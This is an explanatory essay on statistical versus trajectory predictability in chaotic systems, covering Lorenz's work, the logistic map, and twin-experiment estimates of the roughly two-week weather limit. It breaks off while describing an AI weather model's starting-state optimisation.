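# Statistical predictability when individual paths cannot be predicted: weather, climate and AI ecosystems

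## What can be forecast in a chaotic system

In weather and climate science, predictability is the extent to which knowledge of a system allows true statements about its future. It depends heavily on what is being forecast. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon two months from now, but they can estimate the odds of a wet season, and climate scientists can estimate how much the planet would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. All three forecasts concern the same atmosphere and the same physics, but the first depends on the exact course of events, while the other two concern averages and frequencies. An AI ecosystem consists of many AI systems, their users and the platforms through which they interact. In such a system, too, it may be possible to forecast the average behaviour of a million agents but not one agent's next action.

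The *state* of a system is the complete list of numbers that describes it at one moment. A pendulum needs two numbers, its position and speed. A typical model of the atmosphere needs more than a million (Brayshaw, 2018, *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*), which give the wind, temperature, water vapour and pressure at the points of a three-dimensional grid. A *trajectory* is the sequence of exact states that a system passes through over time. A system is deterministic if each state can lead to only one next state. *Chaos* is deterministic behaviour in which small differences between states grow until the states are unrelated. *Atmospheric Predictability* (Kalnay, 2008) reproduces the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's short description of chaos, which says that exact knowledge of the present would be enough to determine the future, but approximate knowledge is not enough to determine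 it even approximately.

### Lorenz's two runs

Lorenz came across chaos by accident, shortly before a 1960 conference in Tokyo. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had built a simple model of the atmosphere with twelve variables to test whether simple statistical formulas could forecast as well as the model's equations. To look more closely at one stretch of simulated weather, he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. When he returned an hour later, the computer had simulated two months of weather that looked nothing like the original run.

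When two runs of his weather model diverged, Lorenz suspected a bad vacuum tube. The cause was rounding. He had started the second run from a printout that gave three decimal places, but the computer worked with more. In *The Essence of Chaos* (1993), Lorenz writes that the difference between the runs doubled about every four days until all resemblance was gone somewhere in the second month. Nobody measures temperature and wind to three decimal places everywhere, so if the atmosphere behaved like the model, long-range forecasting was impossible.

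In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) considered systems whose variables stay within fixed bounds. Such a system must eventually come arbitrarily close to a state it has already been in. If small differences stayed small, the system would then follow its earlier path and keep repeating itself, at least approximately, forever. So small differences must grow in any bounded system that never settles into repetition. The argument gave no time scale for the atmosphere, and Lorenz allowed that the limit on prediction might be a few days or a few centuries.

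Lorenz illustrated this using a model of convection with only three variables. The height of each peak in one variable almost exactly determined the height of the next. He idealised this relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number if it is below one half, otherwise double its distance from 1. Under this rule, called the tent map, a sufficiently small error doubles at every step.

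### An error that doubles

The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is the tent map in different coordinates. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943. If 0.3 is a measurement, the true value might be 0.300001.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026 |
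| 18 | 0.106097 | 0.002092 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.379361 | 0.008351 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.91 |
| 21 | 0.219305 | 0.128112 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.996854 | 0.171089 | 0.83 |

Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, and at step 20 the two runs are nearly at opposite ends of the range. The growth is uneven because each step multiplies a small error at x by the steepness of the map there, |4 − 8x|, which is almost 4 near the ends of the range and zero in the middle. Between steps 16 and 17 the gap shrinks from 0.071 to 0.027 because both runs are then close to 0.5.

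The *Lyapunov exponent* averages this unevenness out. For a map f it is the long-run mean of the logarithm of the steepness along a trajectory:

λ = lim (1/n) [ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)|], as n → ∞.

A positive λ means that small errors grow exponentially, on average by a factor of e^λ per step. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, proves that the logistic map has λ = ln 2. He converts it to the tent map, whose steepness is 2 everywhere except at its peak, by a change of coordinates that does not change the exponent. The *error-doubling time* is ln 2 divided by λ, which is exactly one step for the logistic map and was about four days in Lorenz's toy model of the atmosphere.

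Better measurement therefore extends the forecast only slightly. Making the starting error ten times smaller delays the divergence by 3.3 steps, whatever the error was before. Knill's example starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁶, ten billion times smaller than the one in the table, and the two runs still visibly diverge after about 50 steps. Better measurement may help even less in the real atmosphere, because errors in its smallest motions seem to grow faster than errors in its large ones.

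After step 20 the difference can grow no further and only fluctuates. This is *saturation*, the point at which a forecast's errors are as large as those of a randomly chosen realistic state.

### A histogram that does not depend on the start

Sorting the first 36 values of each run, starting values included, into four equal intervals gives the following counts.

| Interval | Run A | Run B | Long-run expectation for 36 values |
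|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 13 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

This is weak evidence taken alone. For about half of the 36 steps the runs are still close together, and in the four steps after that Run B happens to stay below 0.25 throughout. Longer runs settle the matter. University of Victoria's *Ergodic Theory*, a teaching page, shows a histogram of 100,000 values from the same start, 0.3. It is fairly smooth, high at both ends and low in the middle, and it approaches the curve

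ρ(x) = 1 / (π√(x(1 − x))).

The share of time spent below any level a is the area under this curve up to a, which equals (2/π) arcsin √a. For a = 0.25, that is exactly one third. A forecaster who cannot predict the value at step 1,000 can still give a probability of one third that it will be below 0.25, and this forecast is correct for almost every starting value.

Two properties of the map make this possible. One is that the curve is an *invariant distribution*. If a large collection of values has this distribution, applying the rule to all of them leaves the distribution unchanged, even though all but a few of the values change. The tent map shows why. It stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it back over itself, so an even spread becomes two layers of half the density, which add up to an even spread again. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, derives ρ(x) by converting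 this even spread back into the logistic map's coordinates.

One can also check the balance directly. The values that land below 0.25 at the next step are those now below 0.067 or above 0.933. Each group holds one sixth of the total, so one third of the values land below 0.25 at each step, the same share as before. Collections with other distributions quickly move towards this one. The mathematician Thiffeault spread 20,000 random starting values evenly over the interval and applied the map 50 times, after which the histogram followed the curve.

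A forecaster usually has one system over a long time, not many values at one moment, and so needs *ergodicity*, which means that the average along a single trajectory equals the average over the invariant distribution. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem guarantees this for almost every starting value, provided the system does not split into separate regions that trajectories never leave. A run that starts at exactly 0.75 is an exception. It stays there for ever, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, and its histogram is a single spike. The exceptional values have a total length of zero on the line, so a number picked at random has zero probability of being one of them.

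A computer used to check these results rounds at every step, and chaos amplifies the rounding errors, so after about 50 steps the computed run no longer matches the true run from the same start. In *Chaos at fifty*, Motter and Campbell (2013) address this problem with a property called shadowing, which means that a true trajectory from some slightly different start stays close to the computed one for as long as one specifies. The computer has in effect followed a different but equally typical case, so the rounding does not distort a histogram.

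### When the rule changes

Changing the rule can change the invariant distribution. Under the original map, almost every run spends about a tenth of its time above 0.975. With 3.9 in place of 4, no value after the start can exceed 0.975. With 3.2, the chaos disappears and the run settles into alternating between 0.513 and 0.799, so the time it spends below 0.25 falls from one third to zero. A record of 100,000 values from the original map, however accurate, would not by itself have revealed either result. The distribution also need not change gradually with the constant because, as Knill notes, every interval of possible constants, however narrow, contains some that give a negative exponent.

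Lorenz's convection model behaves similarly. When Brayshaw adds a constant term to the equation for one variable, that variable's long-run distribution visibly shifts. Predicting these shifts requires knowing how the system works, and Lorenz later treated this as a separate kind of prediction.

### Scoring a forecast

Meteorologists call the long-run distribution of states *climatology*. They use it as a forecast that requires no knowledge of current conditions, and as a baseline that other forecasts have to beat. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a reference page from Australian weather researchers, defines *skill* as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, which may be climatology, chance or *persistence*, the assumption that nothing will change. The *predictability horizon* of a trajectory forecast is the lead time beyond which it has no skill.

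In the logistic map, the best single guess from climatology is the mean, 0.5, which has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.354. Two unrelated runs typically differ by 0.5. So beyond step 20, using Run A as the forecast gives a larger typical error than guessing 0.5 every time. The error is larger by a factor of √2, or about 41%, and the same ratio holds for weather. According to a user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF (2015), the error of a realistic forecast model levels off at 41% above that of the climatological average.

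The standard score for forecasts of large-scale weather is the *anomaly correlation*. Forecasters take a map, often of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, which is roughly halfway through the mass of the atmosphere. They subtract the climatological average at each point from both the forecast and the observed value, then correlate the two sets of departures. Without the subtraction, a forecast would score well just for having winter colder than summer. A score of 1 means that the departures match in pattern, and a score near 0 means that the forecast has no value.

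If forecast and observed departures from climatology have the same typical size A and no average bias, the mean squared error is 2A²(1 − r), where r is the anomaly correlation. The root-mean-square error is therefore A√2, the saturation level, at r = 0, and A, the same as climatology's, at r = 0.5. The usual threshold for a useful forecast is slightly higher, at r = 0.6, where the error is about 11% below that of climatology. This threshold is empirical, and ECMWF reports that forecasts scoring above about 0.6 still place the largest weather patterns well enough to be useful. Scores tend to be higher when the atmosphere is in an unusual state than when it is near normal. By ECMWF's current figures, its main single forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9.

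## Why weather forecasts are thought to have a finite horizon

In a system with a single error-growth rate, such as the logistic map, better measurement can extend a forecast as far as anyone likes. Suppose that a small error e₀ doubles every T days until it saturates at size S. Saturation takes log₂(S/e₀) doublings, so

predictability horizon = T × log₂(S/e₀).

Skill relative to climatology disappears about half a doubling before the error saturates at S, when it reaches S/√2, but this does not change how much lead time better measurements add. If wind errors double every three days and saturate at a round figure of 10 metres per second, a starting error of 1 m/s gives a horizon of about 10 days, 0.1 m/s gives 20 days and 0.01 m/s gives 30. Each halving of the starting error adds three days. A two-month forecast would need wind measurements accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre per second.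 No observing network could achieve that, but the formula sets no limit on lead time in principle.

Meteorologists generally expect a stricter limit, because the atmosphere contains motions of very different sizes. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and each cloud contains many smaller eddies. Lorenz (1972), in the talk *Predictability*, described how errors spread between these scales. Errors in the coarse structure of the weather, which observing networks resolve easily, double in about three days. Errors in the fine structure, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. Once the fine errors are large enough, they cause errors in the coarse structure, which then grow as if they had been there from the start. Lorenz considered this last claim less firmly established than the two doubling times. If it is right, halving the error in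 the fine structure would extend a forecast of the coarse structure by a few hours at most.

### A sum that converges

Whether this produces an absolute limit depends on how quickly errors grow at ever smaller scales, which depends on how much energy the small eddies have. The *energy spectrum* E(k) describes how a flow's kinetic energy is distributed among motions of different sizes. The wavenumber k is 2π divided by the wavelength, so a large k means small eddies. In turbulent flows the spectrum often follows a power law, E(k) ∝ k^(−p), over a wide range of sizes. The larger p is, the less energy the small eddies have.

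Eddies of size 1/k have a typical speed of √(kE). Size divided by speed gives the turnover time, roughly the time an eddy needs to rotate once:

τ(k) = k^(−3/2) E^(−1/2) ∝ k^(−(3−p)/2).

This is also the only combination of k and E that has the units of time. Lecture slides from ECMWF (2017) take τ(k) as the time that an error needs to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. An error that starts in vanishingly small eddies then reaches the largest ones, whose turnover time is τ₀, after a total time of

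τ₀ (1 + r + r² + r³ + …), where r = 2^(−(3−p)/2).

| Spectrum exponent p | Ratio r between successive terms | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 5/3 | 0.63 | 2.7 τ₀ |
| 7/3 | 0.79 | 4.8 τ₀ |
| 3 | 1 | no limit |

Forecasters can extend the horizon only by observing and modelling smaller eddies, so that errors start at a smaller scale and take longer to reach the large ones. At p = 5/3, each halving of the smallest resolved scale adds only 0.63 times as much as the previous halving. The first five terms of the sum make up 90% of the total, and the first ten make up 99%. At p = 3, every halving adds the same amount, and the horizon grows without limit, much as it does in a system with a single growth rate.

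The atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum, at different scales. In the aircraft measurements used by Durran and Gingrich (2014) in *Atmospheric Predictability: Why Butterflies Are Not of Practical Importance*, p is close to 5/3 at wavelengths below about 400 kilometres and moves gradually towards 3 at longer ones. The steeper large-scale part increases the sum but contributes only a few terms, so it cannot make the sum infinite. Whether the sum converges therefore depends on the spectrum at small scales.

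The same measurements give E as about 200,000 m³/s² at a wavelength of 400 kilometres. The formula then gives a turnover time of about 10 hours, and multiplying by 2.7 gives 27 hours for errors in arbitrarily small eddies to reach this scale. Dimensional analysis doesn't determine the numerical factor in front of τ, so the 27 hours is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It agrees with Lorenz's estimate that fine errors take "a day or so" to affect the coarse structure.

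### Lorenz's 1969 model

Lorenz had reached the finite limit three years before his talk, by calculating how errors pass between scales. Leung, Leutbecher, Reich and colleagues (2019) retrace his method in *Atmospheric predictability: revisiting the inherent finite-time barrier*. Lorenz started from the two-dimensional vorticity equation, which describes a flat, frictionless flow that carries its own spin with it. He derived from it an equation for a small difference between two flows, and averaged that equation over many possible differences. He assumed that the errors had the same statistics at every place and in every direction. Such averages always depend on more complicated ones, so he also needed a *closure*, an assumption that expresses the complicated averages in terms of the simpler ones.

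He then sorted the motions into bands, each covering a factor of two in size. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024), a review of Lorenz's work in the 1960s, describes the result as a system of 21 linear equations. If Z is the list of error energies in the bands, the system is

d²Z/dt² = CZ.

Each entry of the matrix C measures how strongly errors in one band accelerate the growth of errors in another. Lorenz calculated C from a spectrum he chose himself, with p = 5/3. When the error in a band saturated, he stopped its growth but let it keep contributing to error growth in the other bands. The calculation ended when every band had saturated.

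When the initial error was confined to a very small scale, it saturated the smallest motions first and the largest last. Motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. The time between the saturation of one band and the next shrank towards small scales in proportion to 2^(−βK), where K numbers the bands from large to small. Lorenz found β = 2/3 for p = 5/3 and β = 1/3 for p = 7/3, matching the values of (3 − p)/2 from the turnover-time argument. He did not run the case p = 3, but he expected β = 0 there, and so no limit on predictability, by extending the line through his two results.

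That extrapolation is in doubt. When Leung and colleagues ran Lorenz's model with p = 3, they found β = 0.05, which would make the horizon finite, though only just. They also simulated the two-dimensional flow directly, in five pairs of runs that differed only in a small initial disturbance, and found β = 0.24. The gap suggests that Lorenz's simplified model may represent error growth poorly in this case, and they could not explain why their results disagree with the simple scaling argument. The dispute matters less for the atmosphere, because its smaller motions have p close to 5/3, and Leung and colleagues reproduced Lorenz's result for that value.

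### What better wind measurements gain

In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) estimated that errors in the small scales reach full size within a fraction of a day. He estimated that after a day or so they have produced errors of about one degree in temperature and 1 m/s in wind at the larger scales, and that these larger-scale errors then double every three days.

Suppose that a better observing network cuts the error in the measured large-scale wind from 1 m/s to 0.1 m/s. After one day, the small scales have raised the error back to 1 m/s. The error then takes the same 10 days as before to reach 10 m/s, so the horizon moves only from 10 days to 11. If errors had only one growth rate, it would move to 20 days.

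| Error in the measured wind | Horizon with one growth rate | Horizon with errors from small scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 10 days | 10 days |
| 0.1 m/s | 20 days | 11 days |
| 0.01 m/s | 30 days | 11 days |
| none | no limit | 11 days |

This slightly understates the benefit of the better network, because the small scales also add to the error of the poorer forecast. If the two errors are independent, so that their squares add, the poorer forecast lasts about 9 days and the better network adds two days. Either way, reducing the large-scale measurement error from 0.1 m/s to zero adds less than an hour. The 11-day figure depends on the assumed saturation level and on a constant doubling time, whereas real error growth slows as errors become large. Lorenz put the absolute limit for day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

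### The real butterfly effect

The title of Lorenz's 1972 talk included the question of whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Popular accounts usually illustrate the butterfly effect with his three-variable convection model from 1963. Palmer (2024) argues in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that this confuses two claims. In the 1963 model, a forecaster can reach any lead time by making the initial error small enough. The 1972 talk informally described Lorenz's 1969 work, in which he proposed that beyond a certain lead time, reducing the initial error doesn't help unless it is removed completely. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) gave this stronger claim its name. Mathematically, the claim is that beyond that lead time, the later state no longer depends continuously on the initial state.

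Palmer illustrates the claim with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose the model forecasts well for 7 days, and errors grow twice as fast each time the size of the smallest resolved motions halves. Halving the width of the boxes then adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75, and even infinitely many halvings bring the total to only 14 days. Palmer chose the factor of one half for illustration. The factor that follows from p = 5/3 is 0.63, which would give a total of 19 days.

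Palmer reconciles the finite horizon with deterministic equations by arguing that the horizon has a *singular limit*. As the initial error shrinks towards zero, the horizon approaches 14 days, but at exactly zero it becomes infinite, because infinitely small boxes and an exact starting state would give an exact solution. Reducing the error without eliminating it therefore cannot extend the horizon beyond about 14 days.

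Whether real fluids behave this way is partly a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to a viscous fluid. For two-dimensional flow the mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya settled the matter in the twentieth century, and her result appears to contradict Lorenz. As Leung and colleagues explain, it implies that

error at time T ≤ L(T) × initial error,

where L(T) is finite. For any lead time, a small enough initial error therefore keeps the forecast good.

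However, L(T) can be very large, because it depends exponentially on the squared velocity gradients in the flow, which are strong in small eddies. Each added range of wavenumbers contributes the integral of k^(2−p) to those squared gradients, and for p < 3 the total keeps growing as a model resolves finer detail. L(T) stops growing only when the model resolves eddies so small that viscosity smooths them out. Until then, the initial error would have to fall exponentially with resolution to keep the forecast good, but moving the error to smaller eddies reduces it only as a power of their size. Weather models would need grids at least ten million times finer to reach the viscous range. Every feasible model of the two-dimensional equations therefore has a finite horizon, even though the equations themselves have none in theory.

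In three dimensions, the theoretical question was open when Palmer, Döring and Seregin reviewed it, and in 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody yet knew the answer. He linked it to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered no, with a proof by an AI system and a version in the proof-checking language Lean. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), in the proof a smooth force drives a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inward, shrinking and spinning faster until the flow becomes singular in finite time.

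That proof does not settle whether the real butterfly effect occurs. It shows that some flow, under some smooth force, becomes singular. Lorenz's claim is about how long two nearly identical turbulent flows take to become unrelated, and flows can be unpredictable in this sense without becoming singular. The same applies to a paper that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted on 20 November, which argues that flows can become singular without any outside force. Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, that they had not yet released the numerical calculation on which their argument depends.

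Singular flows might be a poor guide to ordinary turbulence. Bradshaw (2024) studied the possibility that one initial state allows several solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations. In theory, such solutions could separate faster than flows do in numerical studies of predictability. Bradshaw suggests that this difference in speed may arise because multiple solutions would develop around a singular flow.

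The evidence for the real butterfly effect in the atmosphere therefore comes from simulations and forecasts. Palmer, Döring and Seregin conclude from idealised atmospheric models and operational forecasts that the effect exists in an *asymptotic* sense, meaning that it applies to disturbances much smaller than the weather systems of interest but still much larger than the eddies that viscosity smooths out. They also describe it as intermittent, so the limit on prediction is shorter on some days than on others.

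### The equation and the spectrum

Lorenz's 1969 model is internally inconsistent. The two-dimensional vorticity equation by itself produces a spectrum with p = 3, the one case in which he expected no limit to predictability. He obtained his limit by combining that equation with a spectrum with p = 5/3, which the equation does not generate.

Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, tested whether this inconsistency mattered. They rebuilt the model on the surface quasigeostrophic equations, which describe flow driven by temperature differences along a boundary such as the ground, and which do produce p = 5/3. Errors still spread from small scales to large, though somewhat more slowly than in Lorenz's version, and the horizon was still finite. Rotunno and Snyder concluded that the spectrum largely determines how errors grow and that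 the choice of equation is secondary. More sophisticated turbulence models from the 1970s and 1980s also gave finite limits for p = 5/3.

Another objection is that Lorenz's equations are linear until saturation. Robert and Rosier (2001), in *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows*, used the full nonlinear equations for two-dimensional flow without viscosity and found that nonlinearity can make the large-scale motion more predictable. They present this as the opposite of Lorenz's picture, though the conflict may be smaller than it sounds, since two-dimensional flows tend to have steep spectra, in which the small eddies have too little energy to disturb the large ones much. The result is still a reason not to apply the 1969 model to the largest atmospheric patterns, where the spectrum is also steep.

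In a doctoral thesis, Leung found that the steep range strongly damps the fast error growth in the neighbouring part of the 5/3 range in simplified turbulence models. The fast growth may therefore become visible in global weather models only when they begin to resolve motions of a few kilometres.

### Errors that start at large scales

Durran and Gingrich accept the mechanism but doubt that today's forecasts fail because of small eddies. They point to a second experiment in Lorenz's 1969 paper that later researchers largely overlooked. Lorenz placed the same absolute amount of error in the largest motions instead of the smallest, and the flow lost its predictability just as quickly. With p = 5/3, errors travel down to small scales much faster than they travel up. A slight error in the large-scale flow soon saturates the small eddies, then spreads back up almost as if it had begun there.

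Large motions have far more energy than small ones, so the same absolute error is a much smaller fraction of their total. A 100% error in the energy at a wavelength of 10 kilometres equals an error of 0.2% at 400 kilometres, because 40^(−5/3) is about 0.002. If butterflies all over the world flapped together and produced a 100% error at 10 centimetres, an error of a billionth of one percent at 400 kilometres would degrade the forecast about as much. Observations of the large-scale flow are far less accurate than that.

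Durran and Gingrich compared their version of Lorenz's model, in which error growth slows gradually before saturation, with 100-member ensemble forecasts of two winter storms on the US East Coast. The model reproduced the growth of forecast differences surprisingly well for wavelengths between 40 and 1,000 kilometres. Removing the initial error at all wavelengths below 400 kilometres left the result almost unchanged from six hours onward. When they instead removed the initial error above 400 kilometres, errors at a wavelength of 100 kilometres took about three times as long to reach the same size.

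This evidence limits what the finite horizon can explain. *Practical predictability* is what forecasters can achieve with the models and measurements they have, while *intrinsic predictability* is what they could achieve with nearly perfect ones. Durran and Gingrich's results concern practical predictability and mean that better large-scale measurements would still improve forecasts. In 1972, Lorenz similarly attributed the forecast errors of the time mainly to poor observation of the coarse structure and imperfect models. As those errors shrink, small-scale errors become the main limit on forecasts. Palmer describes an experiment with a physics-based weather model in which errors 1,000 times smaller than today's grew fastest at small scales, as the theory predicts.

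The comparison is also incomplete because the simplified model leaves out the instability through which contrasts between warm and cold air produce large storms. Nor can the model properly represent convective clouds, which are hard to predict and dominate small-scale motion in many regions.

### Could it be a butterfly?

Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer's article, argue that the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas. They say friction between molecules dominates at such a small scale, so the disturbance would turn into heat before it could spread to larger eddies. They distinguish the butterfly claim from sensitive dependence on initial conditions in general, which their objection does not rule out.

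The criticism is a serious objection to the literal image of the butterfly, but it is largely compatible with the literature on the finite horizon. Palmer, Döring and Seregin's asymptotic version already excludes disturbances as small as the eddies that viscosity smooths out. A missed thunderstorm between two weather stations is a large enough source of error, and Lorenz used that example in his talk. He also left the question in his title unanswered. He thought that a butterfly's influence might spread in turbulent air but not in calm air, and that it might be unable to cross the equator from Brazil to Texas.

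Lorenz was more definite that tiny disturbances, such as the flap of a butterfly's wings, would not change how often tornadoes occur over the years, only their order. He argued that if one flap can set off a tornado, any other flap can too, or can just as well prevent one. He added that weekly average temperatures and weekly total rainfall might be predictable further ahead than the weather pattern itself.

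## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

The theory of error growth suggests that weather forecasts have a limit, but it doesn't reliably give that limit in days. The usual figure is two weeks, which many scientists credit to Lorenz. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, an encyclopedia article, instead traces it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. By then, research groups had built the first few models of the global atmosphere and run them from slightly different starting states. Charney's group concluded that five days was a reasonable estimate of how long errors take to double.

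An error that doubles every five days grows sevenfold in two weeks. With a constant doubling time, two weeks would not be an absolute limit. Lorenz (1975) reported that later models generally gave doubling times of two to four days, at which a sevenfold increase takes only 6 to 11 days. Two weeks nevertheless remained the consensus.

Others at the time estimated longer limits or avoided naming one. In *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research recalls showing Charney an experiment in which error growth levelled off at about three weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes another pioneer, Joseph Smagorinsky, who put the limit for large weather systems at three weeks or more, and Lorenz, who was "somewhat reluctant to name a maximum range" without a safety factor.

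Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* that the theoretical work of that period never firmly established an upper bound, partly because the sum of the delays between scales depends on how the scales are divided. A referee replied that turnover times follow a power law, so the steps must be proportional to scale and the division is not a free choice. In either case, estimating the limit in days for the real atmosphere requires more realistic models.

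### Twin experiments

The usual method is to run one model several times from nearly identical starting states and measure how long the runs take to become unrelated. Since every run uses the same model, faults in the model cannot make the runs diverge. If the starting differences are tiny and the model is realistic, this time estimates intrinsic predictability.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran ECMWF's operational model at a grid spacing of 9 kilometres. They ran ten-member ensembles for 20 days from six start dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set of ensembles, the differences between starting states were about as large as the uncertainty in ECMWF's estimates of the current weather, and in the other set they were a tenth as large.

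With ordinary starting errors, the spread of the ensemble saturated after 10 to 12 days, and the anomaly correlation with observations fell to 0.6 at around day 10. With starting errors ten times smaller, the spread saturated after 14 to 15 days, and the correlation fell to 0.6 between days 13 and 15. The reduction therefore extended predictability by only three to five days, because the smaller errors grew to the ordinary size in three to four days.

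A cold spell in northern Europe in early January 2016 shows how forecasts fail at the limit of predictability. The main forecast, started 15 days earlier, missed it. A second forecast, whose starting state differed from the first by a tenth of the normal uncertainty, predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. Temperatures in most of the United States were actually normal or slightly above.

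The growth of the spread closely fitted an equation that Lorenz had proposed in 1982 and others later modified:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the variance among the ensemble members as a fraction of its saturation value. The rate a describes the exponential growth of errors in large weather systems, and the factor 1 − ε stops the growth at saturation. The constant b represents errors that spread upward from small scales, such as those in thunderstorms. They appear even if ε starts at zero. Solving the equation for a perfect start gives the time at which the variance reaches a level ε₁:

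t = (1/(a + b)) ln[(aε₁ + b) / (b(1 − ε₁))].

This time is finite for any positive b, however small, and becomes infinite only at b = 0.

A rough calculation with round numbers from the experiment shows that b can matter even when it is very small. The variance in the ordinary ensembles started at about 1% of saturation, and an anomaly correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 40% of saturation. If the variance reaches 40% after 10 days from ordinary starts and after 13.5 days from starts ten times better, then a is about 0.39 per day and b only 0.0013 per day. Halving today's starting error would add about two days to the forecast, and cutting it to a tenth would add 3.5 days. Removing the remaining tenth would add less than two hours. Zhang and colleagues likewise estimated that halving the error would add two days, and that reductions beyond tenfold might add only hours or minutes. Shen and colleagues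 objected that a and b are adjustable parameters without a clear physical meaning, so a good fit does not confirm Lorenz's theory.

The limit also depends on the size of the weather system. Zhang and colleagues found that errors saturated in less than 3 days at scales below 200 kilometres, in less than 5 days below 400 kilometres and in less than 10 days below 1,000 kilometres. Errors grew similarly in a pair of runs with a US model at a grid spacing of 3 kilometres, which is fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. This suggests that the result is not specific to ECMWF's model, although a single pair of runs is a small test.

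### Would better measurements be enough?

The meteorologists Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh argued in a published comment that the ensembles in these experiments did not realistically represent the errors of either today's forecasts or a better forecasting system. ECMWF's operational ensemble includes disturbances chosen to grow quickly and random changes that represent faults in the model, but Zhang and colleagues had left out both. Dividing all starting errors by ten also reduces them most, in absolute terms, in the tropics and at large scales. Žagar and Szunyogh suspected that this accounted for much of the added predictability at middle latitudes.

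In *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) answered the first objection with data from ECMWF's 50-member operational ensemble. Its spread grew faster for the first two days but at nearly the same rate afterwards, and its first ten members gave almost the same result as all 50. They had left out model faults on purpose because they wanted to estimate intrinsic predictability. On the tropics and large scales, they replied that the scale of the starting errors matters little once the errors are small enough, because such errors soon spread to all scales.

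The reply by Sun and colleagues is convincing on intrinsic predictability, but it narrows the practical claim. They conceded that better starting states alone would "surely not" provide the extra five days, because forecast models would also have to improve. They also acknowledged that the estimate could change once global models have grids finer than about one kilometre and fully resolve convective clouds.

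Other twin experiments give somewhat different limits. In one by the atmospheric scientist Falko Judt, described by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2019), two simulations started out nearly identical, but after 17 days neither could be used to predict the other. Judt said that perfect observations would allow almost perfect daily forecasts for only six or seven days. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested ICON, a physics-based model developed in Germany, with ten sizes of starting error, from today's uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. The first tenfold reduction steadily extended the forecast horizon, but further reductions added less and less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

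| Twin experiment | When predictability ends | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Spread saturates | 14–15 days |
| Zhang and colleagues | Anomaly correlation falls to 0.6 | 13–15 days |
| Judt, described by AGU | Weather patterns become unrelated | 17 days |
| Selz and Craig | Variance reaches 25% of saturation | 12–13 days |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. A variance of 25% of saturation corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between two runs, which is stricter than the usual 0.6. With the values of a and b above, the stricter threshold shortens the horizon by about two days. These experiments therefore support a limit of roughly two to two and a half weeks for large mid-latitude weather systems, if the models represent small-scale error growth correctly.

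### Starting states found with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) challenges this limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast is a neural network trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, to calculate the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the two most recent states. It makes longer forecasts by using its own output as the next input.

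Vonich and Hakim searched for starting states from which GraphCast would reproduce weather that had already happened. They began with the ERA5 state x₀ for a given date, ran a forecast and calculated its error L against the weather that followed. Since GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can efficiently calculate how L depends on every number in the starting state. They then repeatedly adjusted the state in the direction that reduced the error,

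xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η ∂L/∂xᵢ,

where η sets the size of each step. They first matched two days of weather, then lengthened the period three days at a time.

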